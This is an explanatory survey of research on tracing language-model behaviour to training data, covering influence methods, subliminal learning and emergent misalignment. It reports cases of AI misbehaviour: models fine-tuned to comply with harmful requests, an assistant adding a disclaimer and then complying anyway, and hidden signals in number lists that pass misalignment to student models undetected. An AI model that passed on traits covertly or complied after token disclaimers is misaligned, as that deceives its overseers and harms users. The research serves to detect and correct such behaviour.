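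Chang and colleagues introduced the tail-patch score to check whether the retrieved passages affect the model. They train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measure how much the probability of the answer rises. They start from the same finished model for each passage. If the model gives "Detroit" a probability of 40 percent and one step on a passage raises it to 42 percent, the passage scores 2 percentage points. A method's score is the average over its ten highest-ranked passages for each question.

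This takes much less computation than removing passages and retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces a model's grammatical knowledge to its training text, used about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to check its attributions by retraining.

However, the tail-patch score shows which passages would push the finished model further towards the answer, while a user probably wants to know where the model learned it. The model may have learned the fact from a supporting passage early in training and have nothing left to learn from that passage. When a fact appears more than 10,000 times in C4, fewer of TrackStar's top passages state it. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learned such facts early and that the gradients have since shrunk.

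The tail-patch score also suits gradient-based methods, since a training step moves the parameters along the passage's gradient. But the results show that a method can use gradients and still score badly.

### Supporting passages and influential passages

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with two search methods that don't use the model. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Gecko is a separate network that turns texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

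The mean reciprocal rank measures how well each method finds supporting passages. It is 1 divided by the position of the first supporting passage, averaged over the questions. If that passage ranks first for one question, fourth for another, and is missing for a third, the values are 1, 0.25 and 0, and the mean is 0.42. A second language model labeled which passages supported the fact, and its labels were wrong in a little over a tenth of the cases that people checked.

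| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Questions with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Dot product of gradients, without steps 3 and 4 | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Keyword search is much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raise the probability of the answer two and a half times as much. The plain dot product does badly on both measures. Without the scaling in step 4, it often returned long, irrelevant passages, much as plain influence picks out outliers for image classifiers.

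A smaller test makes it unlikely that keyword search scored low on influence because it picks poor supporting passages. The test used 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state. One training step on a sentence known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.41 for sentences chosen by BM25 and 0.90 for those chosen by TrackStar. TrackStar kept its lead when Chang and colleagues reworded the prompts in two ways. These sentences came from outside C4, though, so the test shows how training on them would change the model, not which passages it originally learned from.

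The gap depends on whether the model already knew the answer. For facts it got right, the known supporting sentences scored 0.32 and TrackStar's choices scored 0.69. For facts it got wrong, the scores were 1.10 and 1.42, which are much closer in proportion. Supporting sentences do seem to teach the model something when it doesn't already know the fact. This suggests that part of the gap arises because the test is run at the end of training, and that supporting passages influenced the model more than their tail-patch scores imply.

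Repetition can also leave a true source with little influence. If fifty documents state a fact, the model would still learn it without any one of them, so each has almost no influence, even if the fifty together are the model's only source. A list of the most influential passages could then omit all fifty and still be correct about each passage it includes. This may partly explain why gradient methods so often missed the right documents when Yu and colleagues repeated an invented fact fifty times.

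Researchers disagree about which passages a tracing method should return. *DataDignity* (2026) trains models on invented encyclopedia articles and scores methods on whether they rank the documents that most likely support a response. By that standard, returning an influential passage that does not state the fact is a mistake. That standard is right for someone checking whether Cadillac started in Detroit. But a developer who wants to know why the model gives an answer, or to change it, needs the passages that influence the answer.

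### Shared names, common answers and a gaming podcast

Many of the passages that do not state the fact make sense as grounds for a guess. Chang and colleagues describe several kinds.

Some of the passages are about people who share the subject's first name. For the answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage is a biography of Alemayehu Mariam, a political science professor in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. The second is a short comment from someone who loved a song by Alemayehu Eshete. The model may have had no information about Shumye, and may have associated the first name with Ethiopia and Ethiopia with its capital. For the answer that Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in Paris, the top passage is about a Jean-Baptiste who turned *2001: A Space Odyssey* into 569 animated GIFs.

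Some passages make an answer more likely regardless of the question. About 62 percent of TrackStar's top passages contain at least part of the answer. When the model wrongly gave "English" as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages was a website's error message, repeated many times, about an entry being available only in English and various other languages. Others contain a different fact of the same type. The top passage for "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney" is about how Gerlaw City was named after Robert Gerlaw.

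A few passages contain a hint that a person would also use. When asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the model answered "Dutch". The top passage doesn't mention his language, but it says he was born in Amsterdam, and most readers can infer the answer from that. This explanation is intuitive even though the passage does not strictly support the answer.

Finally, some passages are noise. For the answer "Detroit" (the city where Cadillac started), the top passage is an announcement for a podcast about games and comics. Chang and colleagues say that such cases are relatively rare. They suspect that long or repetitive passages rank too high because a passage's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so many slight resemblances can add up to a high score. That may explain the repeated error message, but the podcast announcement is only a few lines long, so its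 high rank must have another cause.

The passage about the Californian professor may be more informative than a supporting passage would be, although it looks nearly as absurd as the podcast. If a keyword search had found an obituary of Shumye, a user would probably conclude that the model knew where he died. The passage about the professor suggests that the model was guessing, which is a good reason to check the answer, but the list of passages doesn't show how the model combined them. Asking the model where several invented people called Alemayehu died would test this. If it always answers "Addis Ababa", the first name alone is enough to produce that answer.

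Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 answers marked wrong, and for 28.5 percent of them TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were right. The model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset had "comedian", and placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom where the dataset had Australia, though both countries have one. For most of the 1,592 answers, the passages matched the question or answer only in part, which again suggests that the model was guessing. A developer can use these results to see which errors come from ambiguous questions and which from a lack of knowledge. Chang and colleagues did not test the lists of passages on people, so it is unknown whether other users would learn the same from them.

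### Larger models and more related passages

Chang and colleagues also trained models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters on the same data. TrackStar found supporting passages more often for larger models and later in training. The researchers conclude that more capable models rely more on passages that state the facts, and that explanations by training example may come closer to human intuition in newer models. However, the gap between influential passages and supporting ones did not close, and the largest model they tested is small by current standards.

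Grosse and colleagues had reported a related trend in 2023, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They estimated influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters, but searched only a small part of the training data and traced few outputs. In larger models, the influential passages were related to the output more abstractly and less through shared words. This improvement differs from the one Chang and colleagues found. A passage that shares the output's theme may be a better reason for it than one that shares its words, but can be harder to recognise as one.

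The influence of a passage also fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the output. To a reader, "Paris is the capital of France" and "the capital of France is Paris" state the same fact. If only one of them has much influence on an answer, a search for influential passages will leave out passages that a person would accept as support.

### How much of the strangeness is error?

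Researchers can tell real influence from error by using training data whose effect is already known. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, trained an existing model further on a few hundred examples, including 20 in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. It then complied with about 90 percent of new harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent after training on harmless examples alone. The 20 examples had therefore caused the behaviour, so a good method should rank one of them as the most influential.

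When the 20 harmful examples made up 8 percent of the training data, three influence estimates ranked a harmful example first for between 0.1 and 7.3 percent of Llama 2's harmful answers. In one case, they traced advice on insider trading to examples about recycling paper and linear regression. A similarity search that compared the model's internal representations of the examples ranked a harmful example first 97.7 percent of the time.

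This is real evidence of error, because the experiment shows what caused the harmful answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked example for a sentence expressing an emotion came from the same emotion category. Influence estimates often failed this test too, but the result is less convincing because this is the identical class test again, which only tests plausibility.

A second approach is to improve the estimate and see whether the explanations become less strange. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) did this with fine-tuning data. Methods like TrackStar are more accurate when they keep more numbers for each gradient, but the index then becomes too large to store. LoRIF treats the compressed gradient of each layer as a table and stores only one column and one row, whose products approximate the full table. A 100 by 100 table then takes 200 numbers instead of 10,000.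 The approximation is crude, but the space it saves allows tables many times larger, which more than makes up for the lost accuracy.

Li, Le and colleagues traced 1,000 responses by OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the relevance of the top-ranked example from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). They compared LoRIF with LoGRA, an earlier influence estimate of the same type, and with similarity search.

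| Method | Average relevance (1 to 5) | Tail-patch score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal representations | 2.83 | 0.144 |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.546 |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986 |

(These tail-patch scores come from one step on eight examples at once, with different training settings, so they are not comparable with those of Chang and colleagues.)

Similarity search found examples that looked more relevant than LoGRA's but had about a quarter of the effect. LoRIF's examples looked more relevant than LoGRA's and also had a larger effect. LoRIF reduced the share of top examples that were completely irrelevant from 31.7 to 17.8 percent, and from 41.3 to 16.0 percent for a model with 70 billion parameters.

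A more accurate estimate removed almost half of the irrelevant examples for one model and more than half for the other. It should have kept them if they had truly caused the responses, so many of them had been selected because of estimation error. The remaining 17.8 percent are harder to explain. A still better estimate might remove them too, or they might affect the response in a way that the judge could not see.

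The argument depends on LoRIF being more accurate, and Li, Le and colleagues tested this by retraining as well. They trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 short texts, then retrained it without each of 50 randomly chosen texts in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs in total, and averaged the effects so that chance differences between runs would largely cancel out. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. The estimates are clearly informative, but a correlation of 0.40 is too low to rely on the ranking of a single example. The 50 texts were also chosen at random, whereas a user would see only the top of the list.

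Removing groups of texts gives a clearer result. In a larger training set of 232,585 texts, Li, Le and colleagues removed the 128 that LoRIF ranked highest for a query and retrained the model. Its perplexity on the query, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, rose by 0.87 on average. Removing the 128 lowest-ranked texts instead lowered it by 0.07. The test covered only ten queries, but 128 texts are less than a thousandth of the data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports a similar check with another gradient method, on sentences that a model had written. The loss on these sentences also rose after retraining without the top-ranked examples.

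Retraining also confirms that similarity search is a poor guide to influence. For GPT-2 small, similarity search scored 0.01 on the linear datamodeling score, which compares a method's predictions with the behavior of models retrained on random halves of the data. LoRIF scored up to 0.34. Similarity search did far better in the experiment with 20 harmful examples because the examples that mattered there formed a small group that looked different from everything else. In a large training set, thousands of examples may resemble a response, and similarity doesn't show which of them affected it.

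In one LoRIF result, a single training dialogue ranked as the most influential example for many sensitive requests that had little in common with it or with each other. Some concerned the psychological effects of verbal abuse, and others a legal case about consumer protection. In the dialogue, a user asks for offensive content under a fictional pretext, and the assistant notes the problem, adds a disclaimer and complies. Similarity search instead returned examples on the same topics as the requests, which had much less effect in the tail-patch test.

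Li, Le and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general pattern of adding a disclaimer and then answering anyway. If so, the dialogue is a better explanation than any example on the right topic, although it would baffle a user who asked about consumer law. It would also be useful to a developer, who could rewrite the dialogue and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but Li, Le and colleagues did not report doing this. An example that ranks first for many unrelated requests could also be an outlier with a large gradient, as in the image classifiers, and LoRIF does not scale gradients to the same length. Tracing a behaviour to training data is harder to check than tracing a fact because there is no equivalent of a supporting passage.

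The choice of method can greatly change the explanation. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding networks like Gecko, or keyword matching. For pairs of training examples, they tested how well one method's scores predict which example another method ranks higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only within a family. Between families, it exceeded 65 percent only for keyword and embedding methods, neither of which uses the model.

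They also read some of the examples that the methods treated as similar. Keyword search often matched stock phrases in the instructions. Methods from the other three families sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. The two share no topic, but both are standard replies that a model gives instead of carrying out a task. An embedding network that uses no information from the model also grouped them, so the grouping is unlikely to be an error specific to gradient methods.

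Schoenegger and Roth point out that the low agreement between families also makes abuse possible. Someone who wants to claim or deny that certain data influenced a model could try several methods and report the one that gives the desired answer.

### Text matches and similar passages

Some systems avoid the problem by making a weaker claim. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that shows users of the OLMo models where parts of a response appear word for word in the training data. The tool's stated purpose is to let users explore where a model "may have learned" certain sequences of words. For each word in the response, it finds the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the training data, then discards any run that lies inside a longer one. A sorted index of the data lets it search several trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

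A match of this kind is easy to understand and verify, but it shows only that the words occur in the training data. The model could have produced them without that document. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that matches work well for memorised facts but don't explain how a model combined several sources, for instance in a translation or a piece of reasoning. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgments and found that 86 percent of the matching tokens were in the model's written reasoning and about 1 percent in the decision itself. Decisions are short, so a low share is expected, but the matches still reveal little about the part of the output that a user would most want explained.

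Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* on Steerling-8B, a model that the company Guide Labs designed to be interpretable from the start. For each part of a response, Steerling-8B lists similar passages from about 11 billion training passages. Under the heading "Similarity not causation", Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that these passages influenced the response. They consider the similarity scores meaningful if the scores reflect the model's own representations, which they say is guaranteed when the same network produces both the representations and the predictions.

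Their system does not quite meet this condition. A separate, smaller network computed the representations of the training passages, and another network converts Steerling-8B's internal state into the same kind of representation. The measured similarity between a response and the passages a user sees therefore depends partly on a model that did not write the response. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the method a proxy for influence.

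Still, similar passages cannot answer the question this list is meant to answer for users, "Where is the output coming from?" In the OLMo-3-7B experiment, the examples from similarity search looked fairly relevant but had little effect. The technical description never claimed that such a list was faithful, but a user who takes it for the model's sources has a plausible explanation that nobody has shown to be faithful.

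## A preference for owls traced to lists of numbers

When a tracing method returns a podcast announcement as the source of a fact about Cadillac, nobody knows for certain whether the announcement had any effect. In experiments on subliminal learning, researchers know the cause because they made the training data themselves and compared it with data that differed in only one respect. A language model names the owl as its favourite animal because it trained on lists of numbers, an explanation that looks absurd even though it is true.

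Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect and described it in *Subliminal Learning*. A later version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The experiment has five steps, and the details here come partly from a replication by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

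1. The researchers take a language model and add a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before every conversation. It begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The model with this prompt is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, for instance by adding up to ten more numbers to "192, 437, 362". In the replication, each teacher produced 30,000 continuations.
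3. A filter discards every continuation that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The replication then kept 10,000.
4. They take the original model again, without the owl prompt, and fine-tune it (train it further) on the number lists. This is the student.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings and count how often it says "owl".

Cloud and colleagues compared the owl teacher's student with the original model and with a second student, trained on number lists that the same model generated without the owl prompt. The owl teacher's student named owls substantially more often than either. The same happened with other animals and with trees. Students trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful or hostile answers, also became misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations,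 such as 666, from the lists.

The effect can be very large. In the replication, one control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06 percent of answers, while a student whose teacher had a Trump prompt did so in about 78 percent. But the effect is unreliable. Students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the matching number lists, and one of the three models, Ministral 8B, hardly changed. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect from prompted teachers in only one of four models.

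### Looking for the owl in the numbers

Cloud and colleagues tried to find the preference in the lists by asking language models to classify them, giving the models labelled examples to learn from, and reading many lists themselves. None of these methods worked reliably. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda teacher's lists from control lists. Given one of each, it would pick out the panda teacher's list about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both teachers overused the same numbers, such as 123 and 678.

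They conclude that no specific number carries the preference. They may be right, but a difference too small to see in one list can still add up over 10,000. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it. In models from the Pythia family, these random lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect. In OLMo models they produced only 5 to 36 percent, so something other than frequency must matter there.

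The preference can also be recovered in words, though not by reading the lists. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a method for this called SALVE. It is based on a proof that, with unlimited unfiltered data, no system prompt makes the lists more probable on average than the one that generated them. SALVE puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go and tunes them until the model predicts the lists well. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt and keeps the sentences that best predict the lists.

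For lists from teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven other, more conventional ways of searching for a prompt never found one that named the animal, in 20 attempts each. SALVE also worked on lists that had no visible effect on the student. The lists therefore contain the preference in a form that only a model like the teacher can decode, so a person who receives them as an explanation cannot learn the preference from them.

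### Why the content of the data need not matter

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain the effect. If a student starts with the same weights as the teacher and takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any input, that step cannot move it away from the teacher.

The idea needs only a short calculation. Let the teacher and student share the weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher then change by a small amount $\Delta_T$, for instance by training on texts about owls. For an input $x$, let $J$ be the table of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs on $x$ now differ from the student's by $J\Delta_T$. If the student reduces half the squared difference by one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by

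$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length is never negative, so the input, which affects $J$, can change the size of the result but can't make it negative. If the teacher took a gradient step that lowered some loss, such as the loss on texts about owls, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it the same.

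A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0, the score for "owl" is $a$, and the output for a number prompt is $2a + b$. Raising the teacher's $a$ to 0.1 also raises its number output to 0.2. The student is trained only to match that number output. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the student to $a = 0.04$ and $b = 0.02$, so its owl score rises although nothing in its training concerned owls. In a student from a different base model, where the number output is $-2a + b$, the same training moves $a$ to −0.04, and the owl score falls.

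The theorem covers one small step of imitating the teacher's full outputs. The owl student is trained for many steps, only on sampled numbers. Its teacher's weights are also unchanged, since the preference comes from a prompt. The theorem shows that meaningless data can carry a trait, but it doesn't explain the owl result by itself.

A demonstration with handwritten digits is closer to the theorem. Cloud and colleagues trained a student that learned to classify digits without training on any images of digits or on the teacher's scores for the ten classes. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), a similar student imitated extra outputs that stand for no digit. Its accuracy averaged 55 percent, compared with about 10 percent for guessing, and ranged from 26 to 76 percent across runs. The imitation steps pointed slightly towards better digit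 recognition 78 percent of the time. The average cosine between the imitation steps and the direction of better recognition was under 0.01, so the student learned from a very weak but persistent alignment.

The theorem also suggests the effect should fail when the teacher and student have different base models, and Cloud and colleagues found that it mostly does. Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. Lists from GPT-4.1 did affect students based on GPT-4o, and vice versa, probably because OpenAI trained both models from the same checkpoint.

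However, a preference can sometimes pass between models that don't share starting weights. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of pairs of small models and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those that passed. When the two models started from different weights and were trained on their data in a different order, 19 percent passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though one of these students gained 61.

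### What carries the preference?

Most experiments with open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight table. Each addition is the product of two thin tables, whose width is called the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

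Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the first of these results to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate at every rank, but lower ranks need higher rates. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 different lists, training all the weights also passed on the preference. Tang and colleagues also saw the effect in Pythia without LoRA. The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong, though LoRA does make the effect much easier to produce.

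Their other main finding has held up better. The preference depends heavily on whether the system prompt in the evaluation matches the one in training. Qwen's default prompt tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The model named wolves 8.9 percent of the time before training. After training on a wolf teacher's numbers with the default prompt, the figures for the best rank were:

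| System prompt in the evaluation | Answers that name a wolf |
|---|---|
| Default Qwen prompt, as in training | 50.4% |
| ChatGPT prompt | 19.9% |
| No text | 13.1% |

The effect can be even stronger when the student trains and answers with the same prompt. With a prompt that called it ChatGPT, the student named wolves up to 97.9 percent of the time. Nief and colleagues also applied the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and this restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. "The model prefers wolves because of these numbers" therefore explains its answers well under one system prompt but poorly under another, and a user who never sees the system prompt cannot know which case applies.

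Nief and colleagues describe earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to "divergent tokens", the few tokens in the teacher's lists that differ from what a model without the preference would predict. Masking those tokens during training eliminated the effect. This would shorten the explanation from thousands of lists to a small share of their digits, but it would be no easier to see what those digits have to do with owls.

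In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how the trait prompt changed the model's internal activity on average. They called this change the teacher's steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to its internal activity. The student's training produced a similar vector. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was generating numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's own shift along its vector removed more than half of its preference.

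Divergent tokens explain where the signal is in the data, and steering vectors explain what the student learns from it, so the two explanations don't really compete. The vector also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, students usually learned to prefer an animal if its vector could make an untrained model name it. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs could not do this, and students did not learn to prefer those animals.

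Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector explains everything. They concluded that the effect needs an adaptive optimizer, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight, but two groups (Tang and colleagues; Feng, Springer and colleagues) have since produced the effect without one.

### Which explanation would help?

Suppose that a developer notices a model's unusual interest in owls and asks where it came from. The experiments supply at least four answers, and there is good evidence for each:

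| Explanation | Evidence | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on these 10,000 lists of numbers | Control lists do not have the effect | Remove the lists and retrain |
| A teacher with an owl prompt wrote the lists | Same comparison | Stop using that teacher's data, or use it only on a different base model |
| Training added an "owl" vector to the model's activity | Changing the vector changes the answers | Counteract the vector, or predict which traits will transfer |
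| The lists fit the prompt "You love owls" | The recovered prompt produces the preference | Check data before training on it |

Training data attribution would ideally return the list of examples, which in this case is probably the least helpful of the four. Nobody can learn anything from reading the examples, and removing one of the 10,000 lists of numbers would presumably make little difference. The examples are useful only if they lead the developer to the whole dataset.

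I think the teacher's identity is the best answer for most people. Once they know that a model with an owl prompt wrote the numbers, the student's preference is at least intelligible, even though the mechanism remains strange. This answer also suggests what to do, but it requires records of where the data came from, which the data itself does not contain. The *Nature* version of the paper likewise argues that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and training data as well as behaviour.

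A vector is more useful to an engineer who can intervene inside the model, but it still needs a label that a person can understand. SALVE supplies something like a label without any records, but its prompts can include invented details. In a test on data selected to encourage flattery, one recovered prompt described a model that would only give compliments, but it also included the invented detail that the model was very judgmental about carbohydrates.

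Even a correct label may not match the student's behaviour. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75 percent of 900 tests, a trait other than the teacher's gained the most, usually a related one. A developer who sees a model favour green might therefore never think to look for a teacher that prefers emerald.

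### Tracing harmful behaviour to its source

Outside such experiments, developers usually see a behaviour first and have to search for the training data that caused it. Emergent misalignment is a good test of this search. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The training examples that cause a violent answer about revenge may contain no violence.

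*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) adapts the influence function to this problem. The ordinary version starts from one particular answer, so it can pick up incidental features of that answer. Concept Influence instead estimates how a training example affects $v \cdot a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the model's internal activity on a prompt $x$ and $v$ is a vector that represents a trait such as "evil". Researchers can then look for the training examples that made the model more evil on that prompt, rather than those that led to particular words.

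In one case, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The most influential training topics included legal terms, tax relief and food by the ordinary measure of influence, and slavery, conspiracy theories and crime by Concept Influence. The second set look like much better reasons, but that is partly because Kowal and colleagues were specifically looking for evil.

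Retraining provides better evidence. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. They removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained, and had another language model rate the new model's answers for evil. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-ranked examples also had a large effect. For insecure code, it raised the evil score to roughly ten times the score from the complete dataset, which was about 1 out of 100.

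They also tried a shortcut that ignores gradients and measures how strongly each example activates the evil vector. It was 20 times faster and often worked well when the bad data resembled the behaviour, as with misaligned opinions. For the wrong maths solutions, it sometimes failed completely, because a wrong sum doesn't look evil and a method that searches for evil-looking examples is unlikely to find it. The shortcut can therefore fail when the true cause is least intuitive, which is when a developer most needs help.

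The shortcut can be enough for ordinary data. Training a model on all of a public collection of human-written conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent that the shortcut rated safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but raised the evil score only to 0.8.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. OLMo 2 7B, an open model, refused certain harmful requests before its developers trained it on preference data, in which each prompt comes with an accepted and a rejected response. Afterwards it still refused these requests on their own, but often complied when they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

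Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, computed the average difference in internal activity between the new, compliant responses and the old refusals. They then looked for training pairs in which the accepted and rejected responses differed in the same way. The top-ranked pair came from a request for a comic trading card showing a real American football player in a crude situation. The accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. Most people would see at once how such pairs could teach a model to comply.

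They tested three remedies by repeating the preference training:

- Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, out of 378,000, reduced harmful responses by 63 percent.
- Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs reduced them by 78 percent, with a small loss in mathematics.
- Removing the data from four of the 20 language models that had written the responses reduced them by 84 percent.

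Removing pairs by this ranking worked better than removing them by a gradient-based method or a language model's ratings, except when the researchers removed only a few pairs. It also cost about $30, compared with $320 and $500 for the other two methods. The third remedy resembles the best explanation in the owl case, because it identifies which models produced the data. The percentages don't allow a fair comparison of the remedies, since each changed a different part of the data, but an explanation that names four models is much easier to act on than a list of 30,000 pairs.

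### Removing influential examples or rewriting them

If a training example caused a behaviour, removing it should weaken the behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that removing examples chosen by influence functions often doesn't have this effect. They studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer, and ranked the fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on this behaviour. One example ranked as helpful paired the question "Could you provide the social security number for Alice from Wonderland?" with a refusal to answer. One ranked as harmful compared two pieces of music about which the model should perhaps have admitted ignorance.

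The researchers took 2.5 percent of the data from either end of the ranking and retrained four models, keeping the order of the data fixed. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. They then kept the questions but rewrote the answers. Rewriting them as refusals made the models decline more often, and rewriting them as attempted replies made the models decline less often. Rewriting random examples in the same way had a smaller effect.

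A second experiment, on refusing dangerous requests, had a similar result. On one set of harmful prompts, the unmodified OLMo 2 7B scored 0.792, where higher is safer. The scores after each change to the supposedly helpful examples, or to random ones, were:

| Change | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Delete them | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Rewrite the answers to refuse | 0.880 | 0.795 |
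| Rewrite the answers to comply | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Rewriting clearly has more effect than deletion. The effect of the ranking is less consistent. On these prompts, it made a difference when the new answers refused, but hardly any when they complied. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, rewriting the answers to comply gave scores of 0.416 for influential examples and 0.631 for random ones. The safer model also did worse on XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests, where its score fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

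Deletion worked for Kowal and colleagues and for Goodfire, so Luo and colleagues' result is not a general rule. Kowal and colleagues used datasets that were half bad, and Goodfire removed about 8 percent of its data. When a smaller share is removed, the model may still learn the same behaviour from the remaining examples. Goodfire also found that swapping responses worked better than deletion, which agrees with Luo and colleagues' result because swapping changes what the model learns from an example.

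However, success with rewriting is only weak evidence for the original explanation. If a model refuses more often after a developer rewrites the answer about Alice, the new answer has had an effect, but the old one may have had none. The influence function predicts the effect of giving an example slightly more or less weight, and Luo and colleagues could not confirm that prediction. The function's ranking can still help a developer choose which examples to edit, even when it explains the model's behavior poorly.

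## Mental arithmetic: what a language model computes and what it says it did

Most users who want to know how a language model reached an answer ask the model. Its reply, called a self-explanation, is usually easy to follow but may not be true. Addition is a good test case because most people know the method taught in school, and researchers have traced the different method that one model uses.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

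Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with 95 without writing any intermediate steps. Inside the model, two main paths work in parallel:

- The size path combines "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" and arrives at "the sum is near 92".
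- The last-digit path registers that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and looks up the stored result that such a sum ends in 5.

The two paths then combine. Of the numbers that end in 5, such as 85, 95 and 105, the closest to 92 is 95.

To find these paths, the researchers trained a replacement model, which imitates the original but uses 30 million features, each active on only a few kinds of input. They worked out what the addition features do by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting which sums activated each feature.

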